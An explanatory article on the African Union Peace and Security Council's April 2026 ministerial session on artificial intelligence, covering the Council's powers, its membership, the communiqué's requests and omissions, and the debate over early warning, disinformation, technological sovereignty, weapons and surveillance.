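# The African Union Peace and Security Council's April 2026 ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence

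## The Peace and Security Council and its earlier meetings on AI

On 16 April 2026 the Peace and Security Council of the African Union (AU) met at ministerial level to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). The AU is an organization of 55 African states, and the Council is its standing body for preventing and managing conflict. The meeting, the Council's 1339th, produced the 20-paragraph *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*. In it the Council backed AI as an aid to conflict prevention, called for Africa to shape and control its own AI, and expressed concern about disinformation, cybercrime and the "potential weaponization" of AI. The Council's ambassadors had first held a session on AI in June 2024, and its ministers had held one in March 2025.

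### The Council's powers and working methods

The Council dates from 2004. Its legal basis is a 2002 African Union treaty, the *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, which describes it as both a decision-making organ and a "collective security and early-warning arrangement". Early warning was therefore part of its mandate long before anyone proposed using AI for it. The AU Commission (the Commission), the AU's secretariat, supports the Council, as does the Continental Early Warning System (CEWS), which gathers and analyses signs of possible conflict.

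AU states elect the Council's fifteen members, ten for two years and five for three, and divide the seats among the continent's regions. No member is permanent or has a veto. The Council aims for consensus, but if it can't reach one, substantive decisions require two-thirds of the members voting. A member that is party to a conflict under discussion presents its case and must then leave.

Article 7 of the protocol lists the Council's powers. The Council can authorize peace support missions and impose sanctions after an unconstitutional change of government. It can recommend that the Assembly, the AU's summit of heads of state, intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Its tasks also include promoting arms control treaties and making sure that outsiders' peace and security initiatives in Africa fit the AU's priorities. A final clause lets it decide on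 "any other issue having implications for the maintenance of peace". The list does not mention technology. The AI communiqués cite Article 7 as a whole, so the Council has never specified which power it is using. The final clause seems the best fit, though the one on arms control could cover autonomous weapons.

Under the same article, member states agree to accept and implement the Council's decisions. How binding a decision is depends on its wording. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, from its first session on AI, the AU Peace and Security Council "appeals to" states to ratify a treaty, "encourages" them to engage with AI strategies, and "requests" the Commission to carry out nine tasks. A government that ignores an encouragement breaks no obligation. Enforcement is weak even where the wording is firm. *Repositioning the AU PSC*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African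 think tank, notes that the Council revived its sanctions committee only in 2024, fifteen years after creating it, and has so far suspended the perpetrators of military coups but not others who wreck peace efforts.

The Council can meet at the level of ambassadors, ministers or heads of state. Ambassadors must meet at least twice a month, and ministers and heads of state at least once a year each. A communiqué's reference number includes PR if it came from a meeting of ambassadors (permanent representatives) and MIN if it came from a meeting of ministers. Articles 7 and 8 of the protocol do not distinguish between the levels in what they may decide, so a ministerial session adds political weight but no extra legal force.

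The chair passes to a different member every calendar month, in alphabetical order. The chair sets the provisional agenda from proposals by the Commission's chairperson and the member states, and no state may oppose including an item. A government that wants a session on a particular subject therefore has a good chance of getting one during its month as chair.

Meetings are closed unless the Council decides otherwise, so the communiqué is the main public record. Members agree on its wording, and the Commission then takes up any tasks they assign it in the text. A Committee of Experts, made up of diplomats from the members' missions, does detailed work for the Council. Some texts get little debate. Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa that follows the Council closely, reports in its *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025) that the Council's secretariat read out a draft statement on Sudan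 for adoption, apparently without extensive discussion. The published documents from that month took an average of seven days to appear.

### Who sat on the Council in April 2026

The Peace and Security Council's membership had just changed. The Executive Council, made up of the foreign ministers of all AU states, elected ten members on 11 February 2026, and the Assembly endorsed the result a few days later, according to Amani Africa's *2026 Election of the 10 Members of the PSC* (2026). The African Union's published decision (2026) lists the ten by region. The other five members, who serve three-year terms, were already in place.

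| Region | Two-year term from April 2026 | Three-year term already running |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Sierra Leone | Nigeria |
| Central | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon | Cameroon |
| Eastern | Somalia, Uganda | Ethiopia |
| Northern | Morocco | Algeria |
| Southern | Lesotho, South Africa | Eswatini |

Of the ten, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sierra Leone and Uganda were staying on. The other six were new or returning after an absence, and Somalia had never held a seat before. Ethiopia took the chair for April, its first turn since rejoining the Council a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Assumes Chairship of AU Peace and Security Council* (2026). The flag-raising ceremony for the new members was on 7 April, nine days before the AI session.

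The protocol requires candidates to respect constitutional government, the rule of law and human rights. The Institute for Security Studies said Gabon's election to the Council seemed to violate that rule, because the junta that took power there later stood for election and won. It also pointed out that the American organization Freedom House rates more than half of the current members "not free". Those ratings matter because the Council discusses how governments should use AI for security, and citizens of several member states might want protection from that use.

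### Three technologies under one word

*Looking into the future* (Amani Africa, 2024) defined AI for the Council's first session on the subject as the use of computer systems for tasks that ordinarily take human cognition, planning or reasoning. Most recent advances come from machine learning, in which a system derives instructions from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The definition is broad, and the Council's texts use "AI" for at least three things that work and fail in different ways.

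A predictive model uses past records of armed attacks, food prices and rainfall to estimate, for example, the probability of fighting in a given district next month. It can raise false alarms or miss real conflicts, and analysts can count both kinds of error afterwards.

Generative models, which include chatbots and the tools used to make deepfakes, produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Deepfakes are fabricated recordings or images of real people. Amani Africa cited reports of deepfakes being used to impersonate political figures during elections in Nigeria and during Sudan's civil war. In such cases the software has usually done what its user wanted, so making it more accurate would make the problem worse.

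AI in weapons is software that helps to find, choose or attack a target. Autonomous weapons, the most extreme case, can select and strike a target without a further human decision. A drone that a person flies and fires by remote control is not necessarily an AI weapon, although it may use AI to navigate or recognize objects.

These categories overlap somewhat. An analyst can have a generative model summarize thousands of news reports and feed the results into a predictive one, and target recognition is itself a kind of prediction. Still, the differences are large enough to matter for policy. Evidence that a forecasting model works does not show that anyone can detect deepfakes reliably, and a rule about targeting software would not cover forecasting or deepfakes. Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, the chairperson of the Commission, addressed the ministers in March 2025. Within three pages, his *Statement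 of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission* (Youssouf, 2025) covers systems that forecast where conflict will break out, deepfake propaganda and autonomous weapons, all under the name of AI. The April 2026 communiqué is similarly broad, with one paragraph asking for predictive analytics in the early-warning system and the next expressing concern about disinformation and weaponization.

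### How AI reached the agenda

The AU Peace and Security Council came to AI through discussions of social media and hacking. On 4 August 2022, with The Gambia in the chair, it held its 1097th meeting, on "emerging technologies and new media". Its *Communiqué of the 1097th meeting of the PSC* (2022) records members' concerns about fake news, hate speech, cyber-attacks and the data-gathering business models of large technology companies. The term "artificial intelligence" appears only once, in the job title of a law professor who briefed the meeting. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost four months later. Members reaffirmed the right of states to regulate these technologies, but also listed surveillance, repression and censorship among the misuses that the Commission should address.

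On 29 January 2024 the Council unanimously adopted a Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace. A Common African Position is an agreed stance that AU states take into global negotiations. Under this one, for example, a state acts unlawfully if it enters computer infrastructure on another state's territory without authorization, and a cyber operation that permanently disables critical infrastructure may amount to a use of force.

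The Council later asked for a Common African Position on AI, and the drafting of the cyberspace position shows what producing one involves. *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! by the lawyer who drafted the position, describes the process. A first version went to the AU's commission of international lawyers in May 2023. Canada funded training sessions for more than 200 diplomats, experts and government lawyers. In August the Council set up a working group open to every AU state, which met in Tunisia at the end of November with German and British funding. The group agreed on nearly everything at that meeting and settled the last paragraphs on 9 January 2024. The process took about eight months from first draft to adoption.

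That is quick for a text that 55 governments had to accept, but the drafters could start from well-established law, and most sections restate a rule and then apply it to computers. The drafter also conceded that the governments' political interests were broadly aligned, because African states were neither the main targets of hostile cyber operations nor leading operators of them. There is much less settled law on AI, and governments that buy surveillance systems or armed drones may not want the same rules as those that do not.

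The Council's 1214th session, on 13 June 2024, was its first on AI itself. Uganda chaired the open, ambassador-level session, which was part of the Council's twentieth anniversary commemorations. The UN Security Council had held its first formal meeting on AI eleven months earlier. The ambassadors asked the Commission for a study, an expert advisory group and a common position, among other things, and called for a Global Compact on AI ahead of a UN summit.

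The Council first discussed AI at ministerial level on 20 March 2025, at its 1267th meeting. Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, presided because Morocco was standing in for The Gambia that month. The session was not on the original programme; according to Amani Africa, a revision added it along with several others. The AI Advisory Group that the ambassadors had requested had first met two weeks earlier. The ministers welcomed it and made many new proposals, including an African charter on AI and a fund.

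The April 2026 meeting was therefore the second at ministerial level and the third devoted to AI itself, not counting a session on 9 March 2026 about how AI affects women's leadership. Ethiopia, which presided, had rejoined the Council after both earlier sessions. Morocco's term had ended at the close of the month in which it chaired, and it was now back after a year away. Among the speakers, Bernardo Mariano Junior, the UN's chief information technology officer, addressed all three AI sessions. Samson Itodo, who spoke in 2024 for the civic group YIAGA Africa, returned in 2026 as chairperson of the Advisory Group.

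### The Continental AI Strategy and the February 2026 summit

While the Council was holding these sessions, other parts of the AU were writing a Continental AI Strategy focused mainly on development. The Executive Council adopted it in July 2024, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* from PIDA, the AU's infrastructure programme. The Peace and Security Council summarizes the Strategy's aims as harnessing AI for development, building capabilities, minimizing risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation.

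The Strategy still addresses security. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) summarizes the framework on which the Commission built the Strategy. The framework treats peace and security as a priority sector. It includes a warning that AI could worsen conflicts through inaccurate predictions and autonomous weapons, and a call for an expert group on AI, peace and security. The Council asked for its own advisory group at about the same time, and Amani Africa insisted that the two groups had to be the same.

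The Strategy is not a treaty and takes effect only as governments write national strategies to match. Few had started when the Council first discussed AI. In June 2024 Amani Africa counted at least seven African countries with national AI programmes, of which only Benin sat on the Council in April 2026. The binding instrument in this area is the AU's Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data, adopted in 2014 and in force since June 2023. In 2022, 2024 and 2025 the Council urged states to ratify the convention, but the April 2026 communiqué does not.

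Coordination between the two tracks was poor at first. Amani Africa criticized the ministers' communiqué of March 2025 for failing to acknowledge the Strategy, which was then eight months old. In April 2026 the Council welcomed the Strategy by name and asked member states to implement it faster.

By then the Assembly had given AI more prominence. At its summit of 14 and 15 February 2026 it took two decisions that the Council later cited. In one, it set the AU's theme for 2027, which combines the plan for a single African air transport market with "new technologies". Aviation comes first in the title, and "new technologies" covers much besides AI. In the other, the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. A champion is a leader who promotes a cause on the AU's behalf. Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, listed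 the post among the summit's health appointments and promised the champions technical and operational support. According to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the summit also decided to hold an AI for Africa conference every year, after the first in Cape Town in September 2025.

Two months later Ethiopia held the Council's rotating chair, so Abiy's own foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, presided when the Council acknowledged the appointment and expressed support for the prime minister's efforts.

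## The meeting of 16 April 2026 and what it decided

Gedion Timothewos chaired the online session on Thursday 16 April 2026. The cover of the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) gives the location as Addis Ababa, the seat of the AU, but *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026), a report by Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, describes the session as virtual.

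Gedion spoke first. Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, then read out a statement from Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, the chairperson of the Commission, whom Amani Africa had expected to speak himself. Three briefings followed. Worku Gachena Negera spoke as director general of the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, a government body. Samson Itodo spoke for the AI Advisory Group and Bernardo Mariano Junior for the UN. Hirut Zemene, Ethiopia's ambassador to the AU, also addressed the meeting, according to ENA.

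The communiqué's list of speakers leaves out at least two governments that took the floor. Nasser Bourita, who had presided over the March 2025 session, took part for Morocco, according to Afeznaoui's *Morocco’s FM Joins AU Peace and Security Talks* (2026). Algeria sent Noureddine Ouadah, its minister for the knowledge economy and start-ups, according to *AU Peace, Security Council* (2026), a report by the Algerian state news agency APS. The communiqué gives no attendance figure. Bourita told a press conference after the March 2025 session that eight of the fifteen members had taken part, according to Morocco's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so a ministerial meeting can be much smaller than the full Council.

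The meeting was closed to the public, unlike the Council's first session on AI in June 2024. Amani Africa's *Monthly Digest on the AUPSC* lists only one open session in April 2026, on hate crimes and genocide. Outsiders know about the AI debate only from the communiqué and from what participating governments chose to publicize about their own speeches. The Committee of Experts had met on 14 April to prepare the session, and its diplomats probably settled much of the communiqué's wording before the ministers met.

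The Council visited Worku's institute on Saturday, 18 April, the date given in Amani Africa's *Provisional Programme of Work of the Peace and Security Council* (2026). Amani Africa's preview of the session had put the visit on 17 April. Members held what Amani Africa calls an experience-sharing session, discussed how AI might promote peace and security, and identified areas where the Council and the institute might work together.

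### AI's place on the April agenda

According to ENA, the meeting placed AI "at the center of Africa's peace, governance, and security agenda". ENA is Ethiopia's state news agency, and Gedion, who chaired the meeting, is Ethiopia's foreign minister. The Council's calendar for the month supports a smaller claim.

Ethiopia's programme for April began with six agenda items in five sessions. It was revised twice, and by Amani Africa's count the Council dealt with nine items in seven sessions. Four of the nine concerned particular countries: the Central African Republic, South Sudan, Somalia and Mali. The others included the effects on Africa of the crisis in the Middle East, the future of AU peace operations, and coordination with the African members of the UN Security Council. Members also travelled to South Sudan for a multi-day field mission. The Council devoted one online session and one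 Saturday visit to AI.

The AI meeting was the only item that ministers handled that month. Ambassadors handled the rest, including the wars. Ministerial slots are fairly scarce, and Ethiopia had reserved April's for AI from the first version of the programme. AI had high-level attention that month, but it was not central to the Council's work.

### Principles without an addressee

In thirteen of the communiqué's twenty paragraphs, the Council states a principle, welcomes something, or calls for action without assigning it to a particular body. These paragraphs matter mainly as a record of positions all members could accept.

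Sovereignty is the most prominent theme. In paragraph 1 the Council reaffirms Africa's "sovereign right" to use AI for peace, security and development, and calls for AI systems in African languages. In paragraph 5 it says that Africa must shape and control its own AI technology and have "AI sovereignty in the entire AI ecosystem". The ministers did not define "AI sovereignty" or "ecosystem". Read literally, the phrase would cover everything from power supply and chips to data and finished applications. Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Amani Africa.

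Paragraph 10 is more specific. In it, the Council "underscores the importance" of industrial policies that support data localization, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. Data localization means requiring data to be stored or processed inside a country or region. Technology transfer would have foreign firms share know-how as well as products, and source code disclosure would have them reveal the code behind their software. Of everything in the communiqué, these measures would affect foreign technology companies most directly. But the Council does not ask governments to legislate or the Commission to draft a model law.

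Paragraphs 8 and 9 concern how people should govern AI. Paragraph 8 lists values including transparency, accountability and full respect for international law. In paragraph 9, the Council advocates "regulatory frameworks/charter" in line with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is the principle that people must keep real judgment over the use of force, though governments dispute what it requires in practice. In March 2025, the ministers had asked the Commission to write an African Charter on AI, with a section on its peaceful use. A year later, they advocated frameworks or a charter, to be developed "progressively", but did not say who should draft them.

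In paragraph 6, the Council says it wants global AI governance to be inclusive and African states to enter negotiations with coordinated positions. That coordination depended on the Common African Position, which did not yet exist.

Several paragraphs give governments credit for their efforts. The preamble mentions an AI policy dialogue that Ethiopia held in May 2025 and a start-up conference in Algiers in December 2024. In paragraph 4 the Council supports Abiy Ahmed's efforts as AU champion, and in paragraph 15 it commends member states that have set up AI institutes, research centres and training programmes. Such credit is common in diplomatic texts, and it gives governments a reason to want sessions like this one.

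### The risks

In paragraph 12, the Council addresses the misuse of AI, naming online crime, false information, breaches of privacy, "technology-facilitated violence" and the use of AI as a weapon, especially where there is fighting. It then turns, "in this regard", to the gap in AI capabilities between Africa and other regions and within Africa, and calls for more electricity, computing power, good data, infrastructure and expertise.

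The paragraph on misuse ends with a request for capacity, where a reader would expect a proposal for dealing with misuse. The request is only loosely connected to the problem. Trained staff and computing power would help an election commission identify a deepfake, but they would also help whoever is making one, and more electricity does little for privacy.

The ministers do not address the threats anywhere else either, except to ask the Commission to include "emerging risks" in its reports. According to Afeznaoui, Bourita had proposed African monitoring and rapid-response mechanisms against manipulated information, but the communiqué includes none. Gedion had warned of misuse by terrorist networks, according to ENA, but the communiqué does not mention terrorism. The Council had been more practical at a session on genocide in April 2025, when, as Amani Africa records, it asked the Commission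 to equip the cyber units in the Continental Early Warning System with technology to automatically detect online disinformation campaigns, especially ethnic or religious ones. The ministers could have repeated that request or asked what had become of it.

### Requests to governments and to the Commission

Paragraph 2 is the only one in which the Council makes a direct request to the member states. The Council "requests" them to implement the Continental AI Strategy faster, including by writing national AI strategies that match two development plans, the AU's Agenda 2063 and the UN's 2030 Agenda. The protocol gives the request some force in principle, but it would be hard to show that a government had ignored it, because the Council did not say how many states should have a strategy or by when. A ministry that has appointed a drafting committee could fairly claim to have sped up its work.

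The Commission received five tasks.

| Paragraph | Verb | Task | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "requests" | Finish the study on AI and the Common African Position | The Council receives both documents |
| 11 | "requests" | Bring AI tools into early warning and related AU systems | No end point |
| 14 | "requests" | Speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI | The fund exists |
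| 16 | "directs" | Explore an African Centre of Excellence on AI | The Commission reaches a view on whether to set one up |
| 19 | "requests" | Monitor AI and send the Council periodic reports | No end point |

The oldest task is in paragraph 7, where the Council asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of the Common African Position and of a study on what AI means for peace, security, democracy and development in Africa. The ambassadors had asked in June 2024 for the study to be done "as soon as possible", and the ministers had asked for the position in March 2025. The Council thereby acknowledged that the work was under way and implied that it was taking too long. It also took note of progress on a policy brief. The Council will still have to consider the texts once the Commission delivers them, and the cyberspace position took months to get from first draft to adoption.

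In paragraph 11, the Council says the Commission is to bring "AI-enabled tools" for conflict prevention into the AU's governance and peace and security structures, above all the Continental Early Warning System. It lists four uses. The first, data collection and analysis, could mean software that gathers news reports and sorts them by place and type of incident. The others are risk mapping, which shows where the danger is greatest; scenario building, which sketches how a crisis might develop; and predictive analytics, which means forecasting models. The ministers did not name any products or set a standard of accuracy.

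The ministers were also more cautious than in 2025, when they asked the Commission to "develop and integrate AI-based early warning systems" that would detect signs of radicalization, community violence and emerging conflict. In 2026 the Commission is to add tools "progressively", with regard to ethics and "capacity constraints". The new wording is easier to meet and may well be wiser given what the Commission can afford, but nobody could show that the Commission had failed to comply. Amani Africa's list of decisions from this session that needed follow-up included the other four tasks but not this one.

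The African Fund for AI would pay for infrastructure and start-ups, with targeted support for technology businesses run by young people. The Council links this to the Youth, Peace and Security agenda, an international programme for giving young people a part in peace work. The communiqué does not specify the fund's size or who would pay into it or run it. The Commission is to proceed "following due process", which presumably means getting approval from the AU organs that control budgets and new institutions. Financing start-ups is very different from the powers that Article 7 of the protocol lists for the Council, so the Council probably could not create such a fund by itself.

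The Centre of Excellence would do research, coordinate policy, train officials and help bring AI into the AU's peace and security work. The Council did not propose a host country. It also encouraged a separate network of national AI centres, so that Africa can speak with "a common and influential African voice". If both were created, they would overlap with each other and with the Advisory Group, and the communiqué does not explain how they would divide the work.

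Under paragraph 19, the Commission and the Advisory Group are to keep monitoring developments in AI and submit "periodic" reports on risks, opportunities and governance, with recommendations on regulation. This loosens an instruction from June 2024, when the Council told the Commission to propose options for governing AI, including its military uses, and to report every six months.

### What the verbs commit anyone to

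The Council uses a fairly small set of verbs in its texts, and they differ in force. It uses "emphasizes" and "underscores" to record an opinion. It uses "encourages" and "calls for" when it would like someone to act, but if it doesn't say who, as with the network of national centres, no one in particular is responsible for acting. "Requests" is stronger when addressed to the Commission, because it then works as an instruction.

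Council requests can still be slow to take effect, even when they concern a single post in a country close to renewed war. In August 2025 the Council requested the urgent appointment of a high-level representative for South Sudan. It repeated the request in October and January, and the appointment took about nine months in all, according to Amani Africa.

"Directs" is the firmest verb the Council uses to instruct the Commission in the AI communiqué, but it applies to the least demanding task, which is to explore whether to establish a centre. The Commission would comply even if it concluded that the AU cannot afford one. The Council uses "decides" only in paragraph 20, where it decides to remain "actively seized of the matter", a stock closing formula meaning that AI stays on its list of concerns.

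None of the five tasks has a deadline, though the Council had set one for a different task a week earlier. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communique of the 1338th Meeting of the PSC* (2026), on the Central African Republic, directs the Commission to study what would happen if the UN peacekeeping mission there shrank or left, to recommend a response, and to report "within two months from the date of the adoption". The report was due on 9 June. The Council also asked the AU's office in Bangui, the capital, for monthly reports on the political, security and economic situation.

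There was good reason for haste in that case because the UN mission was short of money, had already closed some of its bases, and had a mandate that would expire in November 2026. The ministers who discussed AI faced no comparable deadline. But Amani Africa reports that later in April the Council also set a deadline on a broader subject, when it asked for a comprehensive study of AU peace support operations within six months. The request for the AI study was by then 22 months old, and the ministers could have set a six-month deadline for it too.

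The communiqué is also vague about who inside the Commission should do the work. In June 2024 the Council assigned the department for political affairs, peace and security to set up the Advisory Group, in coordination with the department for infrastructure and energy. In April 2026 it addressed the Commission as a whole, except that it gave the Advisory Group a share in the reporting. The fund and the centre concern industry and research at least as much as security, and without a lead department, each department could easily wait for another to begin.

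### What the communiqué leaves out

The text does not mention drones, autonomous weapons or targeting software, and "potential weaponization" is the only phrase that could cover them. It also does not use the word "military", although the Council's first session on AI had asked for frameworks on the use of AI in military operations. The ministers did not name any technology company, or any country or conflict in which AI had done harm. The text mentions Ethiopia as chair, host of the policy dialogue and home of the AU's champion.

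Some of this reticence is habitual. After its session on genocide on 8 April, the Council issued a statement that did not mention Sudan, even though, as Amani Africa points out, some delegates had raised the war there. The Council can be specific when the subject is a single country, and its communiqué on the Central African Republic names three armed groups. Drafters have a strong incentive to stay general in a text on a technology, because fifteen governments with different suppliers and different wars must all accept it.

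Other omissions are harder to explain as diplomacy. The 2026 text leaves out two proposals the ministers made in March 2025, an AU "Watch Center" to follow AI developments and an African forum on AI for peace and security. The Council did not say whether it had dropped them, though the monitoring task in paragraph 19 would cover part of the centre's purpose. The phrase "human rights" is also absent, although Amani Africa had suggested the day before the meeting that the Council might affirm that human rights law applies to AI. The ministers referred to international law in general, humanitarian law and privacy violations.

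The communiqué does not mention women either, which is surprising because the Council had devoted a session to AI and women only five weeks before. In its *Communiqué* (2026) of 9 March, the Council asked the Advisory Group to ensure that the Common African Position covered issues relating to women. It also urged the Commission to build a system, within the Continental Early Warning System, for tracking the risks that AI poses to women, peace and security. The April text discusses both the position and the early-warning system but repeats neither request. Its closest reference to the March session is the phrase "technology-facilitated violence" in the list of risks, which also appears in that session's title.

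Amani Africa's digest for the month says that the communiqué "references the inclusion of women and youth". This is wrong, because the communiqué mentions young people, in the paragraph on the fund, but not women. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026), an article also published by Amani Africa, says that the meeting highlighted the importance of including both groups in AI governance. That could be correct if a speaker raised the subject of women behind closed doors. Amani Africa's preview had predicted a passage encouraging the engagement of women and youth, and the digest may have drawn on that prediction.

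The March request is still in force. In paragraph 7, the ministers asked the Commission to finish the Common African Position "in line with the relevant PSC decisions", which include the decision of 9 March. The April communiqué cites only the 2024 and 2025 decisions by number, so whoever drafts the position will have to look up the March one.

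## What the participants and their critics argue

Every minister had to be able to accept the communiqué, so it shows little of how differently they ranked its aims. Published accounts of their speeches, statements that some of the same governments made elsewhere, and commentary from Amani Africa show the differences more clearly. There are four main positions: adopt AI to prevent conflict, deal first with manipulated information, own the technology, and restrain weapons and surveillance. These positions overlap. Morocco and Algeria have each argued for two, and no speaker whose remarks are public opposed using AI for peace and security.

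### Adopting AI to keep the peace

Gedion made the strongest case for adoption. According to ENA, he told the ministers that AI was already reshaping governments and that adopting it had become a strategic necessity. He expected it to strengthen conflict prevention, early warning and mediation. He also called for urgent regulation, warning that decisions made now would determine whether AI brought peace and development or instability.

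Hirut focused on putting the AU's strategies into practice. She saw the main gains in early warning, analysis and preventive diplomacy (political contact and mediation before fighting starts). She cited Ethiopia's use of AI in government, including "data-driven systems" for public safety, and its investment in education, research and digital skills.

Youssouf had explained more of the reasoning at the March 2025 session, saying that software analyses social media trends, satellite images and economic indicators to detect rising tension or extremist mobilization as it happens, so that the authorities can step in before violence breaks out. Youssouf said mediators can use AI to map each party's interests and grievances, and investigators can use it to spot abnormal financial transactions, which matters more as terrorist groups move to digital currencies and informal banking networks. Youssouf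 also said that extremist groups were already using AI. This is probably the best support for Gedion's word "necessity", because a government that declines to use AI still faces those dangers and forgoes the benefits.

Another argument for using AI, which does not appear in the accounts of these speeches, is the scale of the monitoring task. The Continental Early Warning System covers 55 states, and its analysts can read only a fraction of what people publish in them. Software that sorted the rest, even crudely, would be useful without predicting wars, because it would let the analysts concentrate on the places that looked worst.

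The case still rests on the large assumptions that AI early warning works and that someone will act on the warnings. Youssouf described the technology in the present tense, as something that already works, but he did not name a system or a conflict that one had helped to prevent. ENA's report on the April speeches contains no example either. Several of these uses are also forms of surveillance. A system that looks for signs of radicalization on social media has to process what ordinary people write there, and the government that runs it decides what counts as radical.

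In July 2026 Nigeria, a Council member, discussed the use of AI in conflict prevention and peace support operations during talks on its cooperation with the AU, according to Nigeria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

### Dealing first with manipulated information

Bourita put more weight on harm he thought AI was already doing. He had three concerns, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco committed to developing its own African AI*. The first was governance, where he said manipulated content was changing politics in various countries and steadily eroding trust in institutions. The second was armed conflict, where he worried less about weapons than about people using AI to amplify hate speech and create tension by manipulating information selectively. The third was peacekeeping, where he said operations were becoming more complex because of an excess of data and new "hybrid threats",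 which mix armed force with methods such as hacking and propaganda.

Gedion and Hirut expected AI to help by giving decision-makers more and better information. But a peacekeeping mission that already has more information than its staff can process will benefit only if the software sorts it reliably, because otherwise the staff will have one more stream of alerts to check.

Bourita proposed monitoring and rapid-response mechanisms, which the communiqué left out. Afeznaoui reports that Bourita also proposed systems to detect hate speech and manage information crises, and continent-wide frameworks for dealing with digital platforms.

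There is a good argument for putting them first. A fabricated recording can do damage within hours, while a charter or treaty takes years, so in a crisis a small team that can check a recording and publish a correction the same day may be more useful than either. A large platform can also ignore one small government more easily than 55 negotiating together. Most of this work does not require Africa to build its own chips or models, although a hate-speech detector would have to work in the languages people use. This is one practical reason for the ministers' interest in AI for African languages.

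It is hard to decide what counts as manipulation. Governments would presumably run or fund the monitoring, and a ruling party has an interest in labelling damaging stories as disinformation, especially before an election. In 2022 the Council listed censorship and repression among the misuses of digital technology. Neither news report of Bourita's speech mentions independent oversight, and without it a rapid-response unit could damage public trust as much as the content it was meant to counter.

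### Owning the technology

Bourita also wanted Africa to depend less on foreign technology. The North Africa Post summarizes the thinking as a concern that Africa, without its own tools, would end up managing problems that others had designed. This fits his March 2025 call for "an African AI by Africa and for Africa", as reported in The North Africa Post's *Morocco pleads for ethical, sovereign African AI before AU-PSC*.

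Morocco plans a group of data centres in Dakhla with a target capacity of 500 megawatts. Afeznaoui quotes the government as saying that one part will be "sovereign" and serve national needs, while another will be open to Moroccan and foreign investors. Sovereignty over the site is itself disputed, because Dakhla is in Western Sahara, which Morocco largely controls and which the Sahrawi Republic, an AU member, claims.

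Algeria has pressed for sovereignty in several forums. At the April meeting, Ouadah called for an integrated continental framework for governing AI and described Algeria's own efforts, according to APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026). Foreign minister Ahmed Attaf had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI had become a "key geostrategic factor" and that all states should have equal opportunities to use it. AL24 News' *Algeria calls in New York for equal access to AI technologies* adds that he saw the UN Convention against Cybercrime, whose negotiation Algeria led, as a possible legal basis for states' sovereignty over their data.

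Two weeks before the Council met, African telecommunications ministers adopted a declaration on telecommunications sovereignty for 2026 to 2030 at a summit in Algiers, as reported in Cap Algérie's *Africa adopts in Algiers its roadmap for continental digital sovereignty* (2026). According to Dzair Tube (2026), Sid Ali Zerrouki, the Algerian minister who chaired the summit, later argued that international talks on AI should move beyond declarations of intent to concrete mechanisms for technology transfer, training and knowledge sharing.

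The argument for ownership is particularly strong in security. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, change its product or withdraw it, and its own government may order it to. If the AU lost software that helped it anticipate fighting, the consequences could be much worse than for a shop that lost its AI software. While the AU used the software, the supplier might have access to sensitive data about African conflicts. Foreign systems may also suit African conditions poorly. In its preview of the meeting, Amani Africa warned that without investment and strong governance, Africa would remain largely a consumer of systems that others had designed for different environments.

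Those calling for sovereignty want different things. Attaf asked for access, meaning the ability to use what others have built, while the ministers asked in April for control. A government can have full access to a foreign chatbot without controlling it, and if it insists on seeing the source code, the supplier may withdraw the chatbot. It is also unclear who would hold the control. Attaf spoke of each state's sovereignty over its data, but a continental framework of the kind Ouadah wanted would limit what each state could do, at least if it were binding. Neither kind of sovereignty protects citizens from their own government, which is the critics' main worry.

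### Restraining weapons and surveillance

Amani Africa published two assessments of the meeting, the first more critical than the second. In its April digest, it called the Council's new approach "more realistic, if incomplete" and said that the communiqué did not sufficiently address commitments the ministers had made in March 2025. In the second, an article of 10 June, founding director Solomon Ayele Dersso and researcher Previne Habu presented most of the same gaps as matters to which the Council could give more attention. They thought the meeting could provide a "useful baseline framework" for the rest of the AU.

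Both assessments list four gaps:

- **Weapons.** The ministers did not deal with lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous drone warfare or algorithmic targeting, in which software helps to choose whom or what to attack. Drones have meanwhile become a weapon of choice in several African conflicts.
- **Environment.** Data centres need a great deal of electricity and water, and nearly half of Africa's people have no electricity.
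- **Jobs.** Automation could hit a young population that already has trouble finding work, and so affect social stability.
- **Human rights.** The Council has no framework for dealing with biometric surveillance (identifying people by physical features such as their faces or fingerprints), the misuse of facial recognition, or the spread of what Amani Africa calls digital authoritarian technologies.

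The gaps on weapons and human rights are more serious for the Council, because arms control is among its tasks and its protocol requires prospective members to respect human rights. Other parts of the AU are better placed to deal with water use and labour markets. But the environmental point is relevant to the case for ownership. In the same paragraph, the ministers called for more computing power and more electricity without discussing how to divide scarce electricity between data centres and households.

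The ministers named only one branch of international law, humanitarian law. Human rights law, unlike humanitarian law, also applies in peacetime, when police might use facial recognition on a crowd of protesters. The communiqué's general references to international law include human rights law, but the text has no specific sentence to cite against a government that ignores those obligations.

Dersso and Habu also warn about fragmentation. Several parts of the AU now have AI initiatives, and the two writers want them all to follow a single framework firmly based on the AU's existing law on human rights, data protection and cybersecurity. They suggest that the Council look at how to use the commitments states made when they ratified the Malabo Convention.

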